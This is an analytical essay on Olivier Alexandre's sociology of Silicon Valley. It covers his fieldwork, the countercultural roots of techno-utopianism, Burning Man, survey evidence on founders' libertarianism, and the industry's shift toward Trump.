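# Olivier Alexandre on the ideology and techno-utopianism of Silicon Valley

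## Who is Olivier Alexandre, and what is his account based on?

Olivier Alexandre is a French sociologist who studies how people in the digital industry of northern California work, how they find money and partners, and what they believe. He is a research fellow at the CNRS, France's national research centre, and deputy director of its Center for Internet and Society. His main work on the subject is *La Tech. Quand la Silicon Valley refait le monde*, a book that the Paris publisher Seuil released in March 2023. An English edition, *Tech: When Silicon Valley Remakes the World*, followed in 2025.

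The anthropologist Marc Abélès, in *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest* (2023), a review of the French edition, explains that "tech" in the title means both the industry centred on Silicon Valley and a way of thinking about the future of society. Much of that thinking is techno-utopianism, the belief that new technology will bring about a much better society. Like other writers on the region, Alexandre connects it with the counterculture, the movements of the 1960s and after that rejected established institutions and ways of life and were strong in northern California. The industry relies on venture capital, money that investors put into young companies expecting most to fail and a few to repay the rest many times over. In *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom* (2023), an interview with CNRS News, Alexandre puts the usual ratio at nine failures to one success, both for start-ups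 and for projects inside the large companies.

### From French cinema to Silicon Valley

Alexandre first studied cinema, writing his dissertation on French film and then two books about the film world. In 2012 he held a temporary post at the University of Avignon, where the master's programme needed lectures on digital technology and nobody in the department specialised in it. The departmental secretary advised him to take them on, with a possible job in mind. In his essay for *Retour d'utopie* (Alexandre, Cazals and colleagues, 2023), he recalls that until then he had been suspicious of Silicon Valley's services and kept his distance from them. While preparing the lectures he came across *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* by Fred Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford. He interviewed Turner, invited him to Paris, and some weeks later raised the idea of a research stay in California.

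Alexandre planned to spend a month or two doing fieldwork on Netflix, which had arrived in France in 2014 and alarmed the film professionals he knew. With Turner's support, Stanford made him a visiting scholar for much longer, and he thought the hard part was over. In University of California Press' *Q&A with Olivier Alexandre, author of “Tech”* (2025), he describes cycling to the Netflix campus in Los Gatos and finding no fences, walls or security. The company had put its memo on corporate culture online, and some employees published technical articles that anyone could read. But the building was harder to enter. Every request went through several rounds with the public relations team, and the study failed because nobody would talk to him without that team's approval.

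Stuck outside, Alexandre looked for a sociology of Silicon Valley as a whole and found none. He attributes this partly to Stanford and Berkeley, the area's two great universities, recruiting scholars who work on national rather than local questions. When Turner became head of his department, he had urged researchers to follow their predecessors in Chicago and Boston, who studied the social and industrial changes of their own day after the Second World War. Alexandre took up the suggestion.

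Alexandre also calls what happened to him at Netflix the "tech transparency paradox". In his essay on *Tech* for the website Rorotoko, he explains that code, companies and people in tech all look open, but are open only to someone who has something to bet, sell or buy. This could be money, programming skill, a network of contacts, knowledge of a foreign market, or even a shared taste for climbing or clubbing, and Alexandre, a French sociologist of cinema, had nothing of the kind.

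Alexandre has an explanation for this paradox, and it is among his better ideas. In *Culture as a Universal Variable* (2022), a journal article whose theme returns in the book's third chapter, he argues that people in the Valley want as many newcomers, projects and offers as possible to reach them, but have time for very few. (The most sought-after venture capitalists were receiving about a hundred requests a day in the mid-2010s.) Publishing the local rules of conduct helps with both problems. Blog posts and talks teach newcomers to arrive on time, answer email the same day, keep messages to five lines and ask for a meeting of 15, 30 or 60 minutes. This does let more people join in, and it also gives established investors an easy reason to turn away anyone who still breaks the rules.

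### The fieldwork

Alexandre went through that filter himself. He spent his days gathering data and writing to people online. Fewer than one in ten replied, and only half of the replies led to an interview. Between six and eight in the evening he went to meet-ups and pitch competitions, where founders present a project in a few minutes. He also had to learn how introductions work there. A person who wants to meet a stranger goes through a mutual acquaintance, who vouches for the newcomer and is owed a favor in return.

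The 2022 article describes the material most fully. It rests on 147 in-depth interviews with entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers, developers, designers, data analysts, journalists, public employees and researchers. Alexandre also made observations in 43 companies and at 38 meet-ups, 28 pitch contests, five conferences, three hackathons and two bootcamps. He used Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, to try to match the region's mix of companies by funding stage, from newly funded firms, usually with no employees, to listed companies with several thousand. When interviewed about his work, he gives a much larger total of over 2,000 observations, but does not define an observation. The article lists 119 companies and events, so either an observation is something smaller than a visit or many of them took place elsewhere.

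Alexandre said in 2023 that the study had taken seven years, and in 2025 that it had taken ten. Fieldwork began in 2015, so seven years runs to 2022, the end date Abélès gives, and ten years includes work on the English edition. The French edition came out in spring 2023. He spent two years on site, presumably including the year at Stanford that he mentions elsewhere. He seems to have spent the last three years updating and rewriting, since he reported 147 interviews in the 2022 article and about 150 interviews and 2,000 observations in both 2023 and 2025. If so, nearly everything that people in the industry told him dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and from before many industry leaders came out in support of Donald Trump. He writes that he finished the book in 2025, right before Trump's second election, but that election took place in November 2024.

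### The population

The people he describes differ a good deal from the popular image of the American graduate in his twenties. About three million of the region's nine million inhabitants work directly or indirectly in tech. Half come from other countries, and the Indian and Chinese diasporas are prominent. The region has around 15,000 companies, whose founders are about 45 years old on average. Philippe Deubel, in *Note de lecture : La tech*, a detailed summary of the French edition, adds that women made up 19 per cent of some 25,000 entrepreneurs in 2022 and US nationals 56 per cent. Alexandre told CNRS News that young American graduates do exist, but that they are typical of the very small minority of companies that end up on the stock exchange.

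These numbers are best taken as orders of magnitude, because Silicon Valley has no administrative borders and, as Alexandre warns, little aggregate data exists for it. Some of his figures also conflict. He gives its area as 200 square kilometres, twice the size of Paris, but its nine million people plainly live on a much larger territory. He told CNRS News that half of the companies have fewer than ten employees. In the table in his 2022 article, 4,338 of 14,568 companies, about 30 per cent, have ten or fewer, and the share would stay below half even if every company of unknown size were that small. His general point that the famous companies hide many smaller ones still holds, since nearly two thirds of the companies in the table have at most fifty employees.

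### The book and the errors it tries to avoid

The French edition has 560 pages and the English 344, and both have three parts. "Space" covers the region, its investors and its culture, "Work" covers founders, companies and programmers, and "Spirit" covers what people in the industry believe and what their critics say. In the English table of contents, two chapters are mainly about belief: the seventh, on the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert, and the eighth, "Technology, a Religion of the Future". The ninth, "The Wolf of Market Street", probably turns to the industry's opponents, since Deubel's summary of the third part ends with protests against Tech and local inequality. The conclusion discusses politics. The two chapters on belief fill 47 of about 270 pages of text, so the ideology of Silicon Valley is one part of Alexandre's broader study of the industry.

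In the University of California Press interview, Alexandre names four errors he set out to avoid. The "mayfly syndrome" is the habit of moving from this year's entrepreneur or product to the next, as a mayfly flies from light to light, and missing what surrounds them. When he began his research, Yahoo! was one of the giants; by the end it was almost a joke in the industry, and a study of it would have become dated. He therefore looked for the organisation that stays the same while the companies change. The "entrepreneurial myth" treats founders as heroes with inborn gifts. Alexandre thinks despising founders is no better than idolising them, because either way nobody asks where their influence and resources come from, or why the rest of society gives them such importance.

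"Techno-moralism" means judging technology as right or wrong, whether in enthusiasm or in condemnation. Alexandre thinks the "Disneyland effect", which comes from living in Silicon Valley, may be the trickiest of the four. Conferences, demonstrations by celebrities, parties and daily announcements keep visitors amused, and they may leave without learning anything about how Silicon Valley works. His answer was to remain an observer and take his time.

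Of these four rules, the one against moralising matters most for how he treats belief. He thinks arguing about right and wrong leads nowhere, because people's convictions are too personal and too deeply rooted in their lives. Instead, he explains insiders' values to outsiders and shows where insiders' conduct departs from them. He therefore doesn't assess whether a belief is true. If he reports that engineers expect technology to defeat death, that is evidence only of what engineers believe. When he criticises the industry, he usually points out a contradiction. The industry presents itself as a meritocracy, he told CNRS News, but functions like an aristocracy built around Stanford and a few thousand individuals; it sells "immaterial" solutions that depend on mining and polluting factories. Even an admirer of the Valley can accept this kind of criticism, but it doesn't apply to people who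 live up to their beliefs, however mistaken those beliefs may be.

He also doesn't keep to the rule throughout. According to Abélès, he concludes that Silicon Valley "has succeeded tremendously and failed terribly", and he calls for supervision of venture capital. In the 2025 interview he declines to say whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or Elon Musk is right about the future, but then objects that treating Silicon Valley as the only model gives its entrepreneurs a monopoly on that future. This is a political judgement that may well be sound, but the interviews alone cannot support it.

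### How far such fieldwork can carry

Long fieldwork is well suited to learning how people talk among themselves, which unwritten rules they follow, and what their beliefs do for them at work. A survey would have revealed little about how introductions work, for instance. But Alexandre's material cannot show what share of people hold a given belief. He balanced his sample by company size and funding and did not select people by opinion. Fewer than one in twenty of the strangers he wrote to gave him an interview, and the views of the rest are unknown. Confidentiality clauses bind many employees even after they leave, and companies try to make a good impression on visitors. Alexandre observed inside 43 companies, and University of California Press advertises that he enters "rooms shut tight to the public", but he says only high-profile journalists get the kind of access to a large tech company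 that he had wanted at Netflix.

Alexandre gained some of his access "in the wake" of Turner, as he puts it. He attended the anniversary of the Trips Festival, a landmark of the San Francisco counterculture, with Stewart Brand, the central figure of Turner's book. He also attended a Burning Man evening at one of the city's most select clubs. Turner, the scholar best known for tracing Silicon Valley to the counterculture, also helped Alexandre to see the Valley. Alexandre's account of its origins is therefore not fully independent of Turner's, though this is no reason to doubt what he saw.

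Abélès admires Alexandre's immersion but sees a more serious gap in the book, which compares Silicon Valley with no other region devoted to new technology. A comparison, Abélès argues, would have helped explain what Alexandre himself calls the Valley's "enigma". The objection is strong, because long hours, migrants far from their families, trust in data and tolerance of failure may be just as common in Bangalore or Shenzhen, in which case they cannot explain what is peculiar to California. If engineers in cities that had no hippie counterculture hold the same hopes for technology, the counterculture explains less than it seems to.

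Alexandre has a partial reply. His 2022 article draws on other scholars' comparisons, chiefly with the technology corridor around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, stressed the collaboration between firms in the Valley, and Ronald Gilson pointed to California's refusal to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Alexandre's interviewees also make comparisons. The start-up blog Startup-Book, in a review called *Tech* (2023), quotes one who had learned to be secretive in Paris and New York and was astonished to hear rivals in California discuss their business openly. But these comparisons concern openness and changing jobs, and do not test the role of belief. The blog's reviewer, who debated Alexandre on French radio and ranks his book among the best on the region, also remarks that describing the region's investors, lawyers and specialised banks does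 not explain why nobody has managed to reproduce it.

Abélès also complains that the account remains within "emic" categories, meaning the terms that insiders use themselves. One example is "players", Alexandre's word for entrepreneurs, investors and engineers. Using these terms makes the description vivid and fair, but it leaves Alexandre with few terms of his own for disputing what the players say. Abélès finds the closing appeal for political control too weak to escape their way of thinking. He would also have liked a closer examination of transhumanism, the view that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human body and mind.

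## What does he mean by the wish to remake the world, and where does he trace it?

People in Silicon Valley say they want to change the world so often that the phrase has nearly lost its meaning, but Alexandre gives it a specific one. Early in *Tech* he writes that entrepreneurs, investors and engineers seek to put the world "into play", by which he means that they want to use new technology to change how it is organised. The French *en jeu* means both "in play" and "at stake". Both senses fit, because once a company offers a new way of finding a taxi or a room for the night, the old arrangement is open to challenge and somebody stands to lose.

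He therefore calls these people players. Sociologists more often write of "agents" or "actors", but Alexandre prefers a word that business English already uses for "big" or "global" companies. The term refers to a mentality and a way of acting, so an investor and a programmer can both be players. Deubel compares the player to an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that no actual person fully matches. An engineer who wants only a good salary doesn't refute such a model, but the model doesn't measure how many engineers want more.

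In *L'industrie du code*, slides for a lecture on the industry, Alexandre (2020) collected the missions that companies announce. Google wants to organise the world's information, and Facebook wants to make the world "more open and connected". These missions are partly advertising, and a product manager quoted in the same slides is more revealing. The manager says that companies once needed an army of people to click through websites and test them, then automated the work and told the testers to learn to code. The manager adds that an AI will sort the bugs as well within five years, and that people can resist the change but it is inevitable. Deubel reports that heads of companies also think change is both desirable and unavoidable. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because someone who takes credit for changing the world can also say, when somebody loses a job, that it would have happened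 anyway.

### Everything as a system

The players' confidence comes from their work. Most of their projects fail, and Alexandre says they accept this because success, for them, means learning something and getting something to work. At first, that means getting code to work. In the chapter of *Tech* on programmers, he explains that developers start without knowing how long a program will take or what it will finally be like, so they have to work by repeated trial and correction.

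From this they draw a general method of treating a thing as a system, collecting information about it, measuring it, improving it and repeating the process. In his Rorotoko essay on *Tech*, Alexandre writes that players extend the method from code to the product and the company, and that some go on to apply it to the body, society and the government. He finds them determined and sometimes naive. They keep improving the system, he writes, "even if the system is not really a system", and a body or a society is quite different from a computer system.

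Alexandre doesn't explain how improving code differs from improving a company or a society, but we can infer it. An engineer who improves a search engine can decide what "better" means, measure it, and restore the old version if the new one is worse. A company is harder to improve, but its owners can at least decide what it is for. In a society, people disagree about the aim, many effects can't be measured, and nobody can undo a failed reform for those who lived through it. Measurement is still useful in medicine and government, where it has long been used well. The reasoning is weak where it extends from code to society, because people who make that move tend to assume the aim is already settled.

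### Technology as the remedy

If society is a system, social problems look like faults in it, and people who are good at repairing faults will offer to fix them. Critics call this attitude solutionism, a word Evgeny Morozov put in the subtitle of *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), next to "the urge to fix problems that don't exist". Alexandre (2020), in *Portrait de la France en startup*, lists Morozov's book among recent attacks on the industry, but his own complaint is nearly the opposite. He told University of California Press that Silicon Valley neglects real problems, such as shortages of food, energy and water, while its solutions have themselves become problems in the form of fake news, obsolete devices and too much information. Its companies encourage a belief in abundance that holds for information but not for natural resources.

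Alexandre gives a longer history of such reversals in *Les ruses de la raison numérique* (2026), his review of a book by Sébastien Broca, a French scholar who studies the internet's critics. In the 1990s, he writes, the young industry promised to break the power of the state, the telephone companies and the culture industries. Its services were supposed to remedy mass surveillance but now organise it. Alexandre also discusses Broca's point that former insiders who denounce the industry struggle to give up solutionism. They recommend alternatives such as the messaging service Signal or the social network Mastodon, which have done nothing to weaken the big companies. This is a severe test for Signal, which can keep its users' messages private whether or not it weakens those companies.

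Alexandre thinks the industry deals with discontent in the same way. He told the press, with some sarcasm, that when people protest because their lives haven't improved as promised, the industry's response is to put money into large philanthropic programmes "led and designed by… technologists". The people who built the system would then also define what is wrong with it and choose the remedy, without the protesters. He names no programme, so this is better read as a hypothesis than a finding. To test it, one would have to count how many of the foundations paid for by tech fortunes let the people concerned choose the remedy.

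Absorption in work may also explain why social problems go unattended, whether or not people believe in technology. In July 2016 Alexandre interviewed Brian Basinger, co-founder of an organisation for which he refuses to raise money from companies or wealthy family foundations. In the passage reproduced in *Tech*, Basinger declines to blame the workers. He says most of them want to do good, though they are a small part of a system he calls sinister. He thinks it is wonderful to work with very clever people on an all-consuming project, but that it affects the mind somewhat as war does, making people short-sighted. They don't oppose the right to housing or social justice, he says, but these are "not part of their consciousness".

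Basinger is one man describing what other people think, but Alexandre himself says something similar. He writes that most people in Silicon Valley pay no attention to the state of the natural world because they have no time to. He adds in the Rorotoko essay that many arrived young, far from the families, churches and politics of their own countries, and had little to do except work.

It matters which explanation is right. Engineers who neglect housing because they trust technology to fix it might change their minds if somebody showed them that it won't, but those who neglect it because they work until midnight will never hear the argument. Overwork can't fully explain the neglect, though, because the philanthropists have noticed the problems and, if Alexandre is right, still turn to technology.

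### The countercultural strand

Alexandre draws on Fred Turner for the history of these ideas. In *Des médias de masse à la révolution numérique*, Turner told Alexandre (2015) that his research started from a puzzle. During the Vietnam War, most Americans saw computers as tools of the state, but when Turner moved to California in 1996 and picked up the technology magazine *Wired*, he found former hippies promoting computers as the symbol of a revolution against the state.

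His explanation begins in the 1940s, when social scientists such as Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson feared that mass media, with one voice speaking to millions, produced authoritarian personalities. They exchanged ideas with specialists around the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was developing cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. Wiener's circle thought of communication as interaction, and favouring networks over hierarchies at that time meant defending democracy against Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

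Turner then divides the counterculture of the 1960s in two. The New Left, centred on Berkeley, formed committees and parties and demonstrated. The new communalists, as he calls them, were grouped around San Francisco. They gave up on politics and expected the world to change through a shared consciousness, with help from drugs, small-scale trade and small-scale technology. They rejected the army's machines but kept the record player. They also took from cybernetics the idea that the economy, society and nature are all information systems. Alexandre's players hold recognisably the same idea, but they want to measure the system and improve it, whereas Turner compares the communalists to surfers, who wanted to feel the system's forces and move with them. Alexandre could have made more of this difference.

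Stewart Brand was the main link between the communes and the computer industry. His *Whole Earth Catalog* told commune-dwellers where to find tools and sold over a million copies. Its offices were less than two kilometres from Stanford, where Brand was close to the artificial intelligence laboratory. The core of his editorial team worked together on and off for thirty years, and the same circle reappeared in the WELL, an online forum founded in 1985, and then in *Wired*. Turner says they taught people to imagine the computer as a tool for transforming oneself, as LSD had been before it. According to Startup-Book's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture by Fred Turner (second & final part)*, Brand's first rules for the catalogue were no art, no religion and no politics. Someone who worked on it objected that it contained all three and that its politics were libertarian.

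Most of the communes collapsed within about a year. Those that lasted longest had authoritarian leaders or a religious structure, and Turner concluded that technology alone can't replace politics. Alexandre makes much the same objection to the players. By 1995 people had nevertheless placed the same hope in computers. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, expected them to end economic crises, inefficient administration and the dominance of large companies.

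Turner's account is convincing as a history of Brand's circle, because he can follow the same people from one publication to the next, but it is less convincing as a history of what the whole industry believes. The same Startup-Book page summarises Christophe Lécuyer's *Making Silicon Valley*, a history of the region from 1930 to 1970 that Alexandre recommends. Lécuyer describes an industry that depended largely on military work. Many of its microwave engineers had socialist leanings and dreamt of abolishing the distinction between capital and labour, while the semiconductor engineers were firmly capitalist. The region's engineers evidently had utopian ideas that did not come from the hippies.

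The publisher's description of Numilog's *La contre-révolution californienne* offers a rival account, presenting the industry as a product of Ronald Reagan's California. Le Grand J's *Au-delà de l’idéologie de la Silicon Valley* announces a book on what the hippie story hides, including the role of venture capital and openly reactionary investors. Alexandre would accept some of this. In the review of Broca, he writes that the industry is much older and much less progressive than the internet years made it seem, and in Astrid's *Pour la Silicon Valley, Trump est vu comme une opportunité* he traces a reactionary minority back to the origins of Stanford. He therefore treats the counterculture as one source among several, but doesn't say how much it explains.

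### Burning Man

Most people in the Valley are too young to remember a commune, and many come from abroad, so Turner's history doesn't fully explain how they acquire the old hopes. Part of an answer is Burning Man, which Deubel's summary describes as a pilgrimage and an initiation rite for the region's young tech workers.

Burning Man began in 1986 as what Deubel calls a family picnic, with about twenty people on a San Francisco beach. *Building by burning?* places it on Baker Beach, where a few friends set fire to a large wooden figure. California later banned the event, and it moved to the Nevada desert, where recent festivals have drawn about 80,000 people. For a week they live in temperatures that fall below freezing at night and pass 40°C by day, as Alexandre told CNRS News. At the end they burn the Man. The ground is so alkaline that it can burn bare feet, according to The Conversation's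 *Why Burning Man is Silicon Valley*. The rules forbid money, and people give away food, drink and performances.

People from the Valley told Alexandre that surviving at Burning Man stimulates creativity and helps them to take their identity apart and find "their" project. His own analysis in *Tech* starts from a word they use constantly, "connection", which can be with other people, with oneself, between the stages of one's life or, on MDMA or LSD, with everything. He argues that the festival puts people through a series of tests that bring "into play" their habitus, the sociologist's term for the lasting habits of judgement and conduct that people acquire from their upbringing and later experience. He also describes players as bringing the world "into play", so at Burning Man they practise this on themselves.

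They also do business. Deubel reports that people in the convoys to and from the desert often talk about raising funds, launching companies and poaching staff. Abélès convincingly concludes from the book that there is no real break between the commercial logic of the Valley and the euphoria of the festival. Although the festival bans commerce, investors can still meet founders there, and sharing a week of discomfort probably helps them get to know each other better than most introductions would.

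Alexandre mainly argues that Burning Man re-enchants the world. For the rest of the year, he writes, participants help to disenchant it by producing digital tools, measuring instruments and methods of calculation. In the desert they recover some of the wonder that their work removes. Workers in the Valley also move often, divorce often and, if they come from abroad, rarely see their relatives, so for some the festival becomes a substitute family. In 2008, 67 per cent of participants were in touch with other "Burners" outside the festival, but that figure covers everyone who attended, not just Valley workers, and may include useful contacts as well as friends.

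Alexandre gives the festival another role that fits less easily with re-enchantment. He says that participants learn skills there that they use in their projects during the rest of the year, and that they come away with an ethos directed towards change. If so, the festival prepares people for the work of disenchanting the world more than it relieves them of it. Both may be true of the same person, but the training is easier to check, since one could follow people home and see what they do differently. The evidence for re-enchantment is mostly what enthusiasts say about a week they chose to spend there.

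Attendance also limits how much the festival can explain. Alexandre told CNRS News that a quarter of the participants come from Silicon Valley. Deubel says that in the mid-2010s the Valley accounted for half of the camps, the groups in which people live on the site. These figures measure different things, since a camp of ten counts as much as a camp of two hundred. A quarter of 80,000 is 20,000 people, less than one per cent of the region's three million tech workers. The total over many years must be much larger, and Alexandre says that many Google and Facebook employees attend, so the festival may matter more than its size suggests. But most people in the industry must get their beliefs elsewhere, possibly at school. In his review of Denis Lacorne's book on the French dream of a Silicon Valley, Alexandre repeats Lacorne's observation that children in northern California present group projects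 to juries of professionals from elementary school onwards.

Turner is now more critical of Burning Man than Alexandre is. In Machine Design's *Burning Man and Silicon Valley’s Tech Culture*, he says that money has entered the gift economy "through and through" and that the rich buy their way in. He now wants to study how systems built for utopian ends lose their political force.

In *From Silicon Valley to Black Rock City*, Willmetts calls Burning Man a microcosm of "The Californian Ideology", the blend of hippies' free spirit and young professionals' zeal for business that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described in a 1995 essay of that name. Alexandre does not mention the essay in his review of Lacorne or his review of Broca, but his account plainly resembles it. He adds a description of how people keep the blend going, by camping together, testing themselves and taking contacts home.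 He criticises Broca for treating tech as a set of texts, and he might well make the same criticism of anyone who begins with an ideology.

### Does the player keep him inside?

Abélès's complaint that Alexandre stays within the insiders' categories is weakest when applied to Burning Man. Where participants speak of connection and magic, Alexandre uses "habitus" and "disenchantment", terms from academic sociology that few of them would use. Even when he uses their word "player", he gives it a definition that they don't.

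The complaint applies more strongly to the word "system". Alexandre hopes his readers in tech will learn the limits of their tendency to see systems everywhere. Yet in the same Rorotoko essay he sets out to view Silicon Valley "as a system" and says that "the system is everything". He may be using the word in one of the senses sociologists have long given it, but he doesn't say which, so it remains unclear why a region is a system when a society is not.

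The term "player" has another problem that Abélès does not mention. It puts investors and engineers in the same game, although an investor can spread the risk over many companies and an engineer at a failing start-up usually has one job to lose. It also leaves out people who live with the results but had no part in the decisions. Alexandre told CNRS News about some of them, including the cleaners and security guards who live precariously beside the campuses, and about the work that companies such as OpenAI send to Nairobi. A case for political control of technology would have to include these people, so he needs another term.

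## How libertarian does he find Silicon Valley, and how does he explain its turn to Trump?

Alexandre told CNRS News that libertarianism, which puts individual liberty first and favours a small state, is one of several currents that influence Silicon Valley, alongside transhumanism and longtermism. This is more cautious than the common description of the region as libertarian. Libertarians, he said, see government as a threat whenever it challenges freedom of initiative, expression or technology. In his *Le Monde* interview of 25 March 2025, which Astrid reproduces, he adds that libertarians disagree about a great deal. But he says people in the Valley are naturally drawn to the idea that the company is the basic political unit and that outside bodies such as states, unions and small shareholders should have as little influence on it as possible.

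This is an odd sort of libertarianism. Small shareholders own part of the company, so someone who believes in liberty and property ought to take their side. A founder who wants to keep them at a distance is defending his own control, and he can do that without wanting a small state in general.

Startup-Book's review *Tech* reports that Alexandre finds a majority of pragmatic progressives and "pro-government libertarians" in Silicon Valley, who mostly vote Democrat and want the state to invest in technology and cut taxes. Even the committed libertarians of the 1990s needed the state. In his review of Broca, Alexandre recounts how programmers around the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a San Francisco group founded in 1990 to defend liberties online, joined forces with lawyers, internet entrepreneurs and politicians such as Al Gore. They won legal limits on the liability of companies that host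 other people's content, and net neutrality, a regulation that requires telephone companies to treat all traffic on their networks alike.

As evidence that libertarians are few, Alexandre notes that 2,600 of San Francisco's 468,000 registered voters, or 0.56 per cent, were registered with the Libertarian Party in the early 2010s. The party was tiny, but registration is a poor measure of sympathy for its ideas. Libertarians who want to influence an election have good reason to register with a party that can win, those who distrust politics may not register at all, and the Valley's many foreign citizens can't. San Francisco is also only one city in the region.

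### What founders told a survey

A survey of technology entrepreneurs is a better guide to opinion. The Startup-Book reviewer points to a September 2017 article about it by the journalist Dylan Matthews. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) gives the full results. The researchers drew founders and chief executives at random from Crunchbase, the database Alexandre used to balance his interviews. After small trial surveys, they registered their predictions and wrote to a separate group of 4,245 people in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) replied, and the researchers excluded 88 who were not American citizens or residents. They also put the same questions to party donors and the general public.

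Three quarters of the entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8 per cent Donald Trump. Good Authority's *America’s tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017) compares this 66-point lead with Clinton's leads of 57 points in San Mateo County and 52 in Santa Clara County, at the heart of the Valley. The researchers also asked respondents whether they would like a government that provided only national defence and police, and, in a separate question, had them choose among four combinations of regulating business and taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

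| Group | Want only defence and police | Would tax the wealthy for social programmes but not regulate tightly |
|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 23.5% | 60.1% |
| Democratic donors | 5.1% | 34.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Republican donors | 68.4% | 20.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 62.5% | 34.5% |

Broockman and colleagues conclude that the entrepreneurs are not libertarians. The first column is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In it, 44 per cent of ordinary Democrats wanted a state with no schools or pensions, although more than half of the same group chose tight regulation and social programmes in the other question. Many people probably agreed with the phrase about being "left alone" without thinking through the rest. The answers on particular policies are more convincing. Of the entrepreneurs, 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even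 if it meant higher taxes, and 76 per cent supported taxes on incomes above $250,000.

These answers fit one half of Alexandre's account very well. 82 per cent of the entrepreneurs wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted unions to have less influence, against 33 per cent of Democrats in the public. Their support for free markets also went beyond protecting their own industry. The researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent called Uber's practice fair and 96 per cent said the same of the florists', while most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists were unfair.

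Alexandre also says that people in the Valley want tax cuts, but most of the entrepreneurs surveyed said they would accept higher taxes. He may have been listening to different people, since the survey covered the whole country and the typical respondent ran a company of about a hundred employees. Respondents could also support a tax in the questionnaire without having to pay it. OSW's *Tech oligarchs in the US*, a commentary from a Polish research centre, reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, began supporting Republicans in response to proposals for extra taxes on California's billionaires. Brin is only one very rich man, but his case suggests that some respondents might answer differently if they faced an actual tax.

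### Progressive employers and a small aristocracy

Alexandre calls Silicon Valley a political paradox because it combines advanced social progressivism (gay marriage, the right to abortion, surrogate motherhood, egg freezing for employees) with an unbridled capitalism that rejects the welfare state and lobbies aggressively. In the survey, 96 per cent of the entrepreneurs favoured same-sex marriage, which supports his point about progressivism. His point about the welfare state may need correcting, since most entrepreneurs would pay for one. However, more of them disagreed than agreed that government runs social programmes well, and they preferred private management.

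The paradox is smaller if the company really is the basic political unit. Employers provide egg freezing, and the large companies also offer health insurance, meals, transport, parental leave and childcare. An engineer who gets all of this at work has little daily reason to miss a public welfare state. A cleaner who works for a subcontractor in the same building has neither these benefits nor a public welfare state. Alexandre describes both the benefits and the cleaners, but he doesn't draw this connection.

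The other contradiction he identifies, between the talk of merit and the aristocracy around Stanford, also has political consequences. He puts about 3,000 of the industry's three million people at the top of the pyramid, among them company heads, leading investors and star engineers. Of those who believe that talent put them there, a progressive may want to open the competition to more people, while a reactionary may see any help for minorities as an attack on the competition itself.

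Alexandre finds the second view in the reactionary tradition that he traces back to early Stanford and describes as small but influential. Its followers fear that affirmative action will lead the country into decline and rule by the mediocre. They want to favour the best minds, who in their view are often white male engineers. Sylvie Laurent's *La contre-révolution californienne* also gives Stanford a central place.

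Alexandre names Peter Thiel, David Sacks and Elon Musk as this line's "distant heirs". The link is easy to see for Thiel and Sacks, who studied at Stanford and in 1995 published a book together against multiculturalism there. It is looser for Musk, who appears in Alexandre's 2023 book as an example of someone who wants both public investment and tax cuts, a common position in the Valley and not a reactionary one. Musk may have changed since then, but Alexandre doesn't say so.

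### Why some of them turned to Trump

In *Le Monde*, Alexandre divides Trump's supporters in tech into three layers. Musk, the investor Thiel, and Sacks, who worked with both at the payments company PayPal and became Trump's adviser on AI, are the closest to Trump. The second layer is people who present themselves as patriots, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The outer layer is opportunists making the best of the situation, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

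Alexandre gives several causes for the turn to Trump. Interest rates had risen, AI required very large investments and was disrupting the industry, and companies felt pressure from Chinese competition and from regulators in Europe and the United States. Joe Biden's administration put Lina Khan, a critic of the big technology companies, in charge of competition policy and began to regulate AI. Investors also felt threatened by three of Biden's plans: social and environmental standards for venture capital, strict rules for cryptocurrencies, and a tax on unrealised gains. The tax would hit them hard because a stake in a young company can be worth a lot on paper for years before anyone can sell it. He thinks many backed Trump more to keep out Kamala Harris than from conviction.

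Some of the grievances were personal. In 2020, when Musk wanted to reopen his factories during the pandemic, an elected Democrat in California told him online, in cruder words, to get lost, and he answered "message received". In 2021, Biden did not invite Tesla, Musk's car company, to a summit on electric cars.

Alexandre also mentions a California bill on AI that caused controversy "before being withdrawn". That is wrong if he means SB 1047, the bill at the centre of the controversy in 2024. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The difference matters for his argument because Newsom is a Democrat, so the industry had a powerful ally in the party it was supposedly leaving.

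General pressures such as higher interest rates and the cost of AI can't explain much by themselves, because they affected the whole industry and, as Alexandre himself says, more tech billionaires supported Harris than Trump. The reactionary tradition is as old as Stanford, so it can't by itself explain a change in 2024. The two explanations work better together, since conviction helps explain who turned to Trump first and Biden's policies help explain why others followed.

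Other writers date the change differently. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, says that libertarians moved towards Trump after his tax reform of December 2017, and that the leading tech billionaires rallied in reaction to Biden's antitrust policy. McGillis (2026) denies that the break began with Biden. Alexandre said the shift was still "unthinkable" in autumn 2023, a year and a half before his interview. Yet in November of that year Malhotra (2023), one of the three survey researchers, already suggested in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that tech elites had moved right on pandemic restrictions, racial equity and free speech. He admitted that he had no survey evidence for this, and he expected the industry to fit neither party.

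Alexandre gives too little weight to fear. He does say that some rallied to Trump under pressure, but Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reports that Trump threatened to imprison Zuckerberg in the summer of 2024, and that Zuckerberg then began to praise him. Calling Zuckerberg an opportunist is accurate but incomplete, because it makes his choice sound freer than it was.

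### A turn at the top

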